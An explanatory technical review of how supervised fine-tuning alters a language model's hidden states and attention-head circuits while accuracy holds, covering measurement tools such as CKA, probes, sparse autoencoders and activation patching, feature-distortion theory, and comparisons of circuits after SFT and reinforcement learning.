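# Supervised fine-tuning that keeps accuracy while changing a model's internal computation, and whether internal regularisers prevent it

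## What supervised fine-tuning trains and how internal change is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on examples of the output its developers want. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and pretraining on large amounts of text gives it general ability. In SFT, each training example pairs a prompt with a target response, and training raises the probability of that response. Developers use SFT to make models follow instructions, write out solutions to mathematics problems, refuse dangerous requests or work in a specialised field.

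Developers usually judge a fine-tuned model by its accuracy on examples held out of training. Accuracy doesn't directly measure the layers between input and output, which can come to work differently while the score stays as high as before. Sometimes the model also loses an ability the pretrained model had. Some researchers have tried to prevent these changes with internal regularisers, which are extra terms in the training loss that penalise unwanted change in intermediate layers. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use models of a few billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to the largest commercial systems.

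### The training loss

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the method, give the standard loss. For a single training example it comes to

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid y_1, x) - \dots - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid y_{<T}, x),$$

and training lowers the average of this sum over all the examples.

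Here $x$ is the prompt, $T$ is the number of tokens in the target response, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of that response, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. All the model's weights are written as $\theta$, and the probabilities it computes as $\pi_\theta$. A target token adds $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.8, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

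This loss is a cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between two probability distributions. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) defines the target distribution as probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on every other token in the vocabulary. Developers often exclude the prompt from the sum. For example, *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of Bangla mathematics problems, applied the loss only to response tokens. It trained one set of models on final answers and another on written reasoning followed by the answer. Including the reasoning means the loss is computed over more tokens, but those tokens are still output text.

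Yu and colleagues make the stronger claim that training on long written reasoning compels a model to internalise the causal structure of the problems, but the formula does not require that. Their survey cites an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content still improved reasoning substantially, which looks more like learning a format.

### Layers, hidden states and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, and the running sum passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

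A layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately, and an attention part, which moves information between tokens. The attention part consists of many attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds in a mixture of their information according to those weights. One head might copy a name from earlier in a sentence to the place where the name comes up again. The output of the attention part is a sum over heads (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024, *QuaRot*), so researchers can remove or replace a single head's contribution and run the rest of the model as usual.

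After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the final hidden state $h^{(L)}$ by a matrix $W$ and converts the result into probabilities with the softmax function. If we leave out a normalisation step, this gives $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(L)})$. The hidden states $h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(L-1)}$ of the earlier layers affect the SFT loss only through their contribution to $h^{(L)}$.

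Training still changes the earlier layers. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight, at any depth, would alter the probability of the target tokens, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. But it has no target for what layer 12, for example, should contain, and a change there that leaves the output probabilities alone doesn't affect the loss. Starting from pretrained weights and taking small steps tends to keep a model near its old computation, but longer training or larger steps weaken this effect.

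### Tools for comparing a model before and after

The simplest comparison is cosine similarity, $h \cdot h' / (\lVert h\rVert \lVert h'\rVert)$, where $h$ is the hidden state of a token in the old model and $h'$ is the hidden state of the same token in the new one. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that DeepSeek had made from them by SFT on about 800,000 examples. The cosines were between 0.79 and 0.96. For checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own outputs instead of supplying targets, they were 0.9998 or higher. So SFT had moved the hidden states much further in these models. The cosines don't show what effect this movement had,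 because cosine similarity depends on the coordinates, and two models can hold the same information in different coordinates.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) removes part of that dependence by comparing relations among examples. Put the old model's hidden states for $n$ examples into a matrix $X$, one row per example, and the new model's into $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, is then

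$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when examples that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Rotating all the hidden states, or rescaling them uniformly, leaves it unchanged.

CKA has well-documented weaknesses. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that shifting some examples, or even just one, far along one direction lowers the score even if the next layer ignores that direction. They also trained networks whose CKA could be raised or lowered with little change in behaviour. They cite Ding and colleagues' finding that CKA barely changes when low-variance components are removed, even when the removal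 significantly lowers probe accuracy. The usual estimator can also give inflated scores on few examples, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from hidden states. It computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from a hidden state $h$, with learned weights $w$ and an offset $b$. A frozen probe keeps the weights fitted to the model before fine-tuning, so it tests whether the property is still readable in the same direction. A retrained probe gets new weights fitted to the fine-tuned model, and tests whether the property is linearly readable at all. Neither probe shows that the model uses the property. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress that a probe can succeed on hidden states that have no causal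 connection to the output.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Researchers don't need to choose a property to look for in advance. Comparing which features are active before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes that an overall similarity score averages out. However, the reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which replacing hidden states with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE raised the model's loss to that of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train the SAE, so it may lack a feature that is present in the model. For example, SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally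 lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them.

Activation patching tests whether a component causally affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the component's activation with its value from another prompt, and checks how the output changes. In the review's example, the prompts ask for the capitals of France and Italy. If an attention head's activation from the Italian prompt turns "Paris" into "Rome", that head carries information about which country the prompt names. Circuit discovery repeats such swaps across many components to find a circuit, a subset of components sufficient to produce a given behaviour. Researchers then check whether the circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour, whether it contains unnecessary parts and whether it leaves out important ones. The results depend on how they do the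 swaps, and a circuit that matches the model on average can match it poorly on individual examples. Backup components also complicate these tests because they can take over when the researcher disables the head that normally performs a task.

KL divergence, finally, compares outputs. At one token position, the divergence of the fine-tuned model $\pi_\theta$ from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in the direction that *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) uses, is

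$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)},$$

with the sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and both probabilities conditional on the same preceding text. It is finer than accuracy, because two models can pick the same answer with very different confidence. A value of zero means identical probabilities on the inputs tested. It leaves open how either model computed them and what happens on other inputs.

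### Drift and degradation

Representation drift means any measured difference between a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, whether or not it is harmful. Internal degradation means the loss of a function that intermediate layers performed. Treating drift as degradation causes much confusion.

A toy example shows how they differ. Suppose a layer holds two numbers per token, with the hidden state $(1, 0)$ for a harmful request and $(-1, 0)$ for a harmless one. The next layer doubles the first number and ignores the second, so its outputs are 2 and −2. If we rotate the hidden states by 90 degrees, to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and change the next layer to double the second number and ignore the first, the outputs are still 2 and −2. A frozen probe that reads the first number now gets 0 for both requests and cannot distinguish them, but a retrained probe separates them perfectly.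 Cosine similarity between the old and new hidden states has fallen from 1 to 0, while CKA is still 1 and the KL divergence between the outputs is zero. Every hidden state has drifted, but the model has not degraded. Even patching between the two models would be misleading here, because inserting the old $(1, 0)$ into the new model gives an output of 0, although the new model works as well as the old one.

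For a rotation matrix $Q$ of any size, $QQ^\top$ is the identity, so $(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW$. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) applied a full random rotation to hidden states from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The average squared distance between the original and rotated states was about 700,000 per input, while CKA stayed at exactly 1. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the hidden states of entire models, including one with 70 billion parameters, because rotated states are easier to store in low precision. Before the states are rounded, the rotation doesn't change the model's output.

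Rotating a transformer's hidden states preserves its output only if the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix share one rotation, because all layers read from and write to the same residual stream (*ARO*, 2026). It also works directly only with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, a quantity that rotation preserves. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, so models that use it must be rewritten beforehand, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. There is no particular reason to expect SFT to produce an exact rotation, but this limiting case proves that hidden states can be far apart without any loss of accuracy.

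A model can also predict text badly even when its internal representations are very similar to the original's. Han corrupted a language model and then trained it to restore its internal representations until CKA with the original reached about 0.99 in each layer. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the original's, and the two models almost never agreed on the most likely next token. Training on the original's output probabilities instead raised that agreement to 98% without improving internal alignment.

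Actual fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices. In 43% of cases, the probe's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) fell by at least 0.05. Retrained probes recovered most of the loss, so most of the information had moved rather than disappeared. Tsatsos found frozen probes much more stable. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. The two results are partly consistent, because how much drift a frozen probe tolerates depends on what it detects. Duan's XSTest probe was also the most stable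 of the four tested, while probes for personal information failed most often.

Evidence of degradation has to come from an intervention, transfer or a newly trained probe. An intervention can show that a component no longer produces an effect it used to produce. Transfer means testing or training the model on another task that needs the same function. If a probe trained on the fine-tuned model fails where one trained on the original model succeeded, the property is no longer linearly readable, though it may still be encoded nonlinearly.

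### Three questions for every case

High accuracy on the training examples may reflect memorisation, in which case a change inside the model is no surprise, so it matters whether the researchers also measured accuracy on unseen examples. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on unseen examples from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on inputs or tasks unlike that data. A model that keeps its held-out accuracy but loses OOD accuracy is still accurate only on data like the fine-tuning data.

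*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA can locate a difference between two versions of a model without showing that it affects behaviour, and that SAEs can list changed features without linking them to the training in question. The paper calls for interventions that test the proposed cause, and for placebo controls that separate the effect of a particular kind of training from generic drift. The controls matter because two training runs that differ only in their random seed already produce somewhat different internals.

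If held-out accuracy is intact, any consequences of the internal change must appear on unfamiliar inputs, in further training, under attack, or in tools that depend on the hidden states. Whether the change matters for these later uses is a separate question from whether the model lost a function. An operator who relies on a frozen probe to flag harmful requests has a problem when the probe stops working, even if the model has lost nothing. The remedy is to refit or realign the probe, which takes much less work than changing how the model trains.

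## Why correct outputs do not determine the computation behind them

Rotating every layer's hidden states together is only one way to change a model's internals while keeping its outputs. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a general rule for what we can infer about a model's internals from its outputs. A model split at some layer can be written as $f(x) = c(h(x))$, where $h$ turns the input $x$ into a hidden state and the head $c$ turns the hidden state into an output. Many pairs $(h, c)$ compute the same $f$, and Sevetlidis calls the set of all these pairs the fiber of $f$.

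By the fiber criterion, the outputs determine a property of $h$ exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fiber. For example, if a bird classifier's hidden states encode the photo's background in one pair but not in another, we cannot find out which pair we have by testing the classifier's answers.

Such pairs are easy to construct. Take any extra information $q(x)$ about the input, append it to the hidden state, and give the model a new head that ignores it:

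$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

Adding numbers to a model's internal representation doesn't change its output on any input if the output layer ignores them. Sevetlidis did this to an image classifier trained on STL-10, a ten-class dataset of objects. The numbers came from a small network trained to encode how an image had been altered, for example by flipping it or changing its colours. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 76.36% and no prediction changed, but the accuracy of a linear probe for the type of alteration rose from 57.32% to 70.34%. With the same number of random values added instead, the probe scored 56.85%, so the extra dimensions alone don't explain the improvement.

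Sevetlidis put the extra information there by hand. The experiment proves that such a change can occur while the outputs stay correct, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning ever produces one.

The criterion also depends on which models we include in the comparison. If the head never maps two different hidden states to the same output, then a model whose output is unchanged by flipping must also have hidden states that are unchanged by it. A language model's final output matrix may come close to meeting this condition, since it turns a few thousand numbers into a score for each of many thousands of tokens. But for a layer in the middle of the model, $c$ includes all the later layers, which can discard information.

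Sevetlidis also compared networks that developed different internals during training. All started from the same kind of pretrained image model and were trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Accuracy was 87.7% with ordinary training and 88.3% with a narrow bottleneck added to the network. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the hidden states vary, was 35.7 with ordinary training and 1.9 with the bottleneck. A probe for the image background scored 88.7% with ordinary training and 82.1% with the bottleneck. The networks' outputs weren't identical, and the bottleneck caused the internal difference, which limits what this comparison shows about ordinary fine-tuning.

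### How much freedom the outputs leave

In the simplest networks, we can describe the whole set of solutions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks, which compute $W_2 W_1 x$ with two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ does not change the output. Unlike a rotation, $Q$ can stretch some directions and squeeze others, so it can lower the CKA between the original and new hidden states. Braun and colleagues even found a solution that performs its task perfectly while its hidden states, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

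Among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the training data fully determine the similarities between examples in the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards these solutions, but low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Held-out accuracy therefore does not determine the hidden layer, even in a linear network.

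*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar difference in nonlinear networks that each draw a single picture, such as a symmetrical skull, by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. One skull network represents the symmetry internally, so a change to its weights can alter both sides of the skull together. Conventional training usually produces separate, tangled pathways for the two sides, even though the picture looks right. The paper argues only that this could happen in large models.

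If many internal solutions have the same training loss, the one that fine-tuning reaches depends on where it starts and the path it takes. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea that this path can damage pretrained features.

### A model with two features

A model with three weights is enough to show the mechanism. Let

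$$f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are pretrained weights, and $v$ is a new head. The true answer is $x_1 + x_2$. Pretraining has given $b = (1, 1)$, which is perfect, and the head starts at $v = 0$. We fine-tune on one example, $x = (1, 0)$, whose correct answer is 1.

The squared error is $(v b_1 - 1)^2$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

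$$\dot v = 2(1 - v b_1)\,b_1, \qquad \dot b_1 = 2(1 - v b_1)\,v, \qquad \dot b_2 = 0.$$

The weight $b_2$ does not change during training, because $x_2$ is zero in the training example. The other two weights change together. If we multiply the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$, the right-hand sides are equal, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its initial value of 1.

Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$. Substituting $b_1 = 1/v$ into $b_1^2 - v^2 = 1$ gives $v^4 + v^2 - 1 = 0$, so $v = 0.786$ and $b_1 = 1.272$. The training error is zero, and the model is also exactly right on any new input with $x_2 = 0$. But at $(0, 1)$ it outputs 0.786 instead of 1.

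The pretrained weights on the two inputs were equal, but the fine-tuned weights are not. If both had grown to 1.272, the smaller head would have compensated and the model would have been right on every input, which would be drift without degradation. Here only one grew, so refitting the head cannot fully correct the errors. The best head for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ together is 0.868, which gives answers of about 1.10 and 0.87.

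Now suppose we freeze $b$ and fit the head first. The head reaches $v = 1$, and the error is zero. If we then unfreeze everything and continue training, both rates of change are zero and nothing moves. The model answers 1 at $(0, 1)$, as it should. (A penalty on changes to $b$ can also correct the answer here, without a separate first stage.)

### The theorem and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for the model $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The input $x$ has $d$ numbers, the matrix $B$ turns them into $k$ features, and the head $v$ combines the features into an answer. The true answer is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, or $w_\star^\top x$ for short. Training minimises squared error by gradient flow.

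The theorem makes four main assumptions. The pretrained matrix $B_0$ is within a distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$, after allowing for rotation. The training inputs span a subspace $S$ with fewer than $d - k$ dimensions, so they leave many directions unseen. OOD inputs vary in every direction. Finally, no combination of pretrained features responds only to directions inside $S$. Then at every moment $t$ during fine-tuning, the OOD error satisfies

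$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

The factor $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. $R_0$ is the space of input directions that the pretrained features respond to, and $S^\perp$ contains the directions missing from training. The cosine is larger when the features depend more on the missing directions. The quantity $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the correct head $v_\star$.

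The proof follows the same steps as the small example. For an input $x$ perpendicular to the training data, fine-tuning does not change the features $Bx$, so the head has to come close to $v_\star$ to answer correctly. But the matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant during training, so moving the head that far also changes the features of the training inputs, and the model then gets those inputs wrong. In the example, a correct answer at $(0, 1)$ requires $v = 1$. Because the matrix is constant, $b_1$ must then be $\sqrt 2$, and the answer at $(1, 0)$ becomes 1.414. The two answers are never both right during training, so stopping early doesn't help.

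If the pretrained features are poor, $\epsilon$ is large and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound doesn't constrain the error. The right-hand side also shrinks as the number of features grows, and it is zero or negative when the starting head is already correct.

Linear probing here means freezing $B_0$ and training only the head, as a way to train a classifier rather than inspect one. Under mild conditions on the angles between the subspaces, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's goes to zero as $B_0$ approaches $B_\star$. Fine-tuning does better on data like the training data, because it can adjust imperfect pretrained features to fit the task and linear probing can't.

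Kumar and colleagues therefore recommended linear probing first, then full fine-tuning. Their proof that this works covers only perfect pretrained features, where linear probing alone already has no out-of-distribution error. They could not prove an upper bound on the error when the features are imperfect, which is the case that matters in practice.

### Results on image classifiers

The experiments used pretrained image models, six datasets for training and held-out testing, and ten OOD test sets. For example, a model trained on North American satellite photos had to classify photos from Africa and Europe. These were the average accuracies:

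| Training method | Held-out accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would choose full fine-tuning over linear probing and lose about seven points of accuracy on unfamiliar data. The gap on unfamiliar data varied a lot between datasets. On ImageNet, fine-tuning was two points better on held-out images, but it scored 52.4% on ImageNet-R, one of the out-of-distribution sets, against 70.6% for linear probing. On DomainNet, where models learned from sketches and classified photos and paintings, fine-tuning was worse on held-out data too, so DomainNet isn't an example of a loss that held-out accuracy fails to reveal.

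Kumar and colleagues then tested the explanation. Even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate that gave the best OOD accuracy, which a developer normally couldn't do, fine-tuning averaged only 61.3% on OOD data, against 67.1% for linear probing. With a pretrained model that had worse features, fine-tuning was more accurate on OOD data, at 71% against 66%. It was also more accurate on CIFAR-10.1, whose images closely resemble the training images, at 92.3% against 82.7%. Both reversals fit the theory, which applies only when the features are good and the shift in the data is large.

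The direct measurements of hidden states support the theory less clearly. On Living-17, a set of animal photos, fine-tuning moved the features of held-out images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The linear theory predicts no movement for inputs perpendicular to the training data. Real OOD photos share many directions with the training photos, so some movement is unsurprising, but a difference of about 11% is weak evidence for a mechanism that requires the first group's features to move and the second's to stay in place. Probing before fine-tuning had a much clearer effect, cutting both distances to 0.0011 or less.

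### Later tests and limits

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) tested the two-stage method on RoBERTa-base, a small text model, with 13 classification datasets. The method was again more accurate than plain fine-tuning on both held-out and out-of-distribution data, and it changed the features less.

They also found a second reason for the smaller change. Their analysis approximates training as a small linear step from the starting weights. In that approximation, the change in the features of an input $x$ is

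$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta^\phi(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the starting head, $\delta_i$ is the model's starting error on training example $i$, and $\Theta^\phi$ describes how much a training step on $x_i$ moves the features of $x$. Fitting the head first makes $\delta_i$ smaller, which is the reason Kumar and colleagues gave. It also makes the head's weights much larger. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, their overall size rose from 0.78 to 31. A larger head amplifies any change in the features, so the model needs less of it to fit the data. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before the second stage, larger heads led almost always to smaller feature changes.

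The larger head can make the model overconfident. On RTE, the probing stage left the average gap between confidence and accuracy about the same but raised the worst gap from 53 to 64 percentage points. Dividing the model's scores by a suitable constant reduced the worst gap to 14 points. The analysis covers a single pass through the data and may not describe longer training well.

Probing first does not always keep the old features from changing when the pretrained network lacks a feature the task needs, a case the perfect-feature proof does not cover. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) describes an experiment in which the network started with 20 correct features and had to learn a 21st from 4,000 examples. While only the head trains, it gives the old features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing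 one. Once full fine-tuning begins and the new feature appears, the head has to move back, and the old features change along with it.

Boursier and Flammarion measured the damage by refitting the head on the original pretraining task and recording the remaining error. Because the head is newly trained, this error indicates degradation and not just drift. Probing first delayed the damage, but by the end it was about as large as with full fine-tuning. Training the head much faster than the hidden layer throughout fine-tuning caused almost no damage. Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite on Living-17, where probing first did better than a higher learning rate for the head. The need for a new feature may explain the difference, though the two experiments differ in many other ways. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, the damaged networks also did worse on new data from the fine-tuning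 task, so ordinary held-out testing would have caught the problem.

A model with undamaged features can still have poor out-of-distribution accuracy, because it may rely on the simplest feature that fits the training data. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) treats this as a separate problem and adds steps to the two-stage method to counter it. One step averages several classifiers that rely on different features.

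There are three gaps between the feature-distortion theory and supervised fine-tuning of language models. The theorem covers two linear layers, while a transformer has dozens of nonlinear ones. We can say exactly which input directions the training data miss in a linear model, but this is harder in a transformer. The text in a large fine-tuning set could also easily span all 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to that layer as it stands. Kumar and colleagues suggest treating each weight of the network as an input dimension, which would leave most directions unseen again, but they left this for future work.

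Language models also rarely start SFT with a random head, because SFT normally keeps the output matrix from pretraining, which already predicts text well. In the two-feature example, starting the head at 0.9 instead of 0 gives a final answer of 0.954 at $(0, 1)$, so most of the distortion disappears. A pretrained head may not be this close to what a new task requires, however. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the features are fixed and fine-tuning changes the model's predictions only through a pretrained output layer. The paper distinguishes this fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift in representations, so a language model that stops doing something after fine-tuning may still have the features for it.

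The theory also doesn't predict how often fine-tuning damages features in practice. Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets, but Kumar and colleagues chose those sets to study distribution shift, and all of them are image datasets. How often this happens in language models depends on the pretrained features, the starting head and the fine-tuning data, and only experiments on language models can measure it.

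## Attention-head circuits after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning

Researchers can look for damage from fine-tuning by comparing the attention heads a language model uses for a task, called its circuit, before and after training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 576 attention heads, trained on science questions with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). After two epochs (passes through the training data), the SFT model's circuit contained 59.0% of the heads in the original circuit, and the RL model's contained 72.5%.

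RL is a useful comparison because it trains on the model's own answers instead of supplied ones, and earlier studies found that it causes less forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained the same model on chemistry questions from the same dataset, SciKnowEval. Accuracy on older benchmarks hardly changed as chemistry accuracy rose under RL, but it fell quickly under SFT as chemistry accuracy approached its highest levels. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar difference in four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters.

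### How the masks find a circuit

The method, differential binary masking, uses pairs of prompts. Suppose the correct option for a chemistry question is B, and a second version of the question swaps the options so that the correct one is D. Let $a_h$ be the output of head $h$ on the first prompt and $a'_h$ its output on the second. The researchers run the first prompt again, but replace each head's output with the blend

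$$\tilde a_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h + m_h\,a'_h,$$

where the mask $m_h$ is a number between 0 and 1. A mask of 0 leaves the head alone, and a mask of 1 gives it the output from the second prompt. If the model now answers D, the heads with masks near 1 carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Other pairs of prompts differed in the molecule or the type of task.

Training then adjusts the masks to minimise

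$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid x, \tilde a) + \lambda \sum_h m_h,$$

where $x$ is the first prompt and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the answer that belongs to the second. The first term is small when the swapped outputs make the model give that answer. The second term adds $\lambda$ for every fully included head, so a head is worth including only if it raises the log probability of the target by more than $\lambda$. A schedule gradually pushes the masks towards 0 or 1. If two heads carry the same information, one of them may be enough, and small differences between runs could decide which one ends up in the circuit.

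Rojas Nunez and colleagues found separate circuits for the original, SFT and RL models. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as $F(C \mid M)/F(M)$, the circuit's performance divided by the full model's. Because faithfulness is relative to each model's own performance, two models can both have faithful circuits and still differ greatly in ability. For example, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, found circuits with faithfulness above 80% for most of their arithmetic tasks, both before fine-tuning, when the model did the tasks badly, and after.

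The paper's new measure, differential circuit vulnerability, counts a head as vulnerable if

$$m_h^{\text{SFT}} < m_h^{\text{RL}} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a chosen margin. This definition leaves out the original model. If the original model didn't use a head and RL started using it, the head counts as vulnerable to SFT, although SFT took nothing away. A head that both kinds of training removed doesn't count. The share of the original circuit that each model kept is therefore a more direct measure of change.

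### How much of the overlap is chance

The original circuit had 297 heads, just over half of the heads in the model. Two parts of the paper give different figures for how much of it survived:

| | Original | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Original heads kept, training curve after two epochs | – | 59.0% | 72.5% |
| Original heads kept, comparison of the three circuits | – | 52% | 68% |
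| Original heads that a random set of the same size would keep | – | 46% | 51% |
| Faithfulness | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

Circuits this large overlap a lot by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include about 137 of the original 297, and the SFT circuit in the three-way comparison included about 154. The RL circuit included about 202, compared with about 153 expected by chance. By this count, the SFT circuit was only slightly more like the original than a random set would be. About 5 of the 16 percentage points of overlap separating SFT and RL would be expected just because the RL circuit is larger.

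Either SFT reorganised most of the circuit, or the masks pick out somewhat different heads each time. Training new masks on the unchanged original model would help to separate these explanations, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues report no such repeat. In other work, circuits vary a lot between repeats. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. Circuits from the same model had an average Jaccard index (the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either) of 0.561, below the 0.8 that the researchers tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

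For the head counts above, the same index is about 0.38 between the original and SFT circuits and 0.52 between the original and RL circuits. Both are lower than the average Méloux and colleagues found for circuits with no training between them. The comparison is rough because they counted connections instead of heads and used gradient-based methods instead of learned masks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a variant of one of those gradient-based methods that gives more stable circuits, so some of the variation between circuits comes from the method rather than the model.

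Circuits can vary and still be informative. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found, for one model and one task, that discovered circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42. Noise in the masks should also affect SFT and RL about equally, so it doesn't obviously explain why RL kept more heads. But without repeated runs, we don't know how large a gap could appear by chance.

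Even a real difference in heads may not mean a different computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. Connections found with one group of words generally worked for the others too, although the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The equivalent test here would be to run the SFT model with only the original circuit's heads active. The published faithfulness values seem to describe each model's own circuit instead.

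Counting heads can also miss changes, because a model can keep the same heads and still route information between them differently. Wang and colleagues found that the connections in a circuit changed two to three times as much as its components during fine-tuning.

### Does the lost circuit explain the lost abilities?

The researchers found the circuits using chemistry questions, so the 59.0% refers to heads the original model used for the task it was about to learn. The forgetting affected other abilities, such as commonsense reasoning, following instructions and writing code. A model that gets better at chemistry may use different heads for chemistry without harming anything else. To link the change in heads to the forgetting, the researchers would have to find the circuits for the older tasks, or restore the lost heads and check whether the old abilities return.

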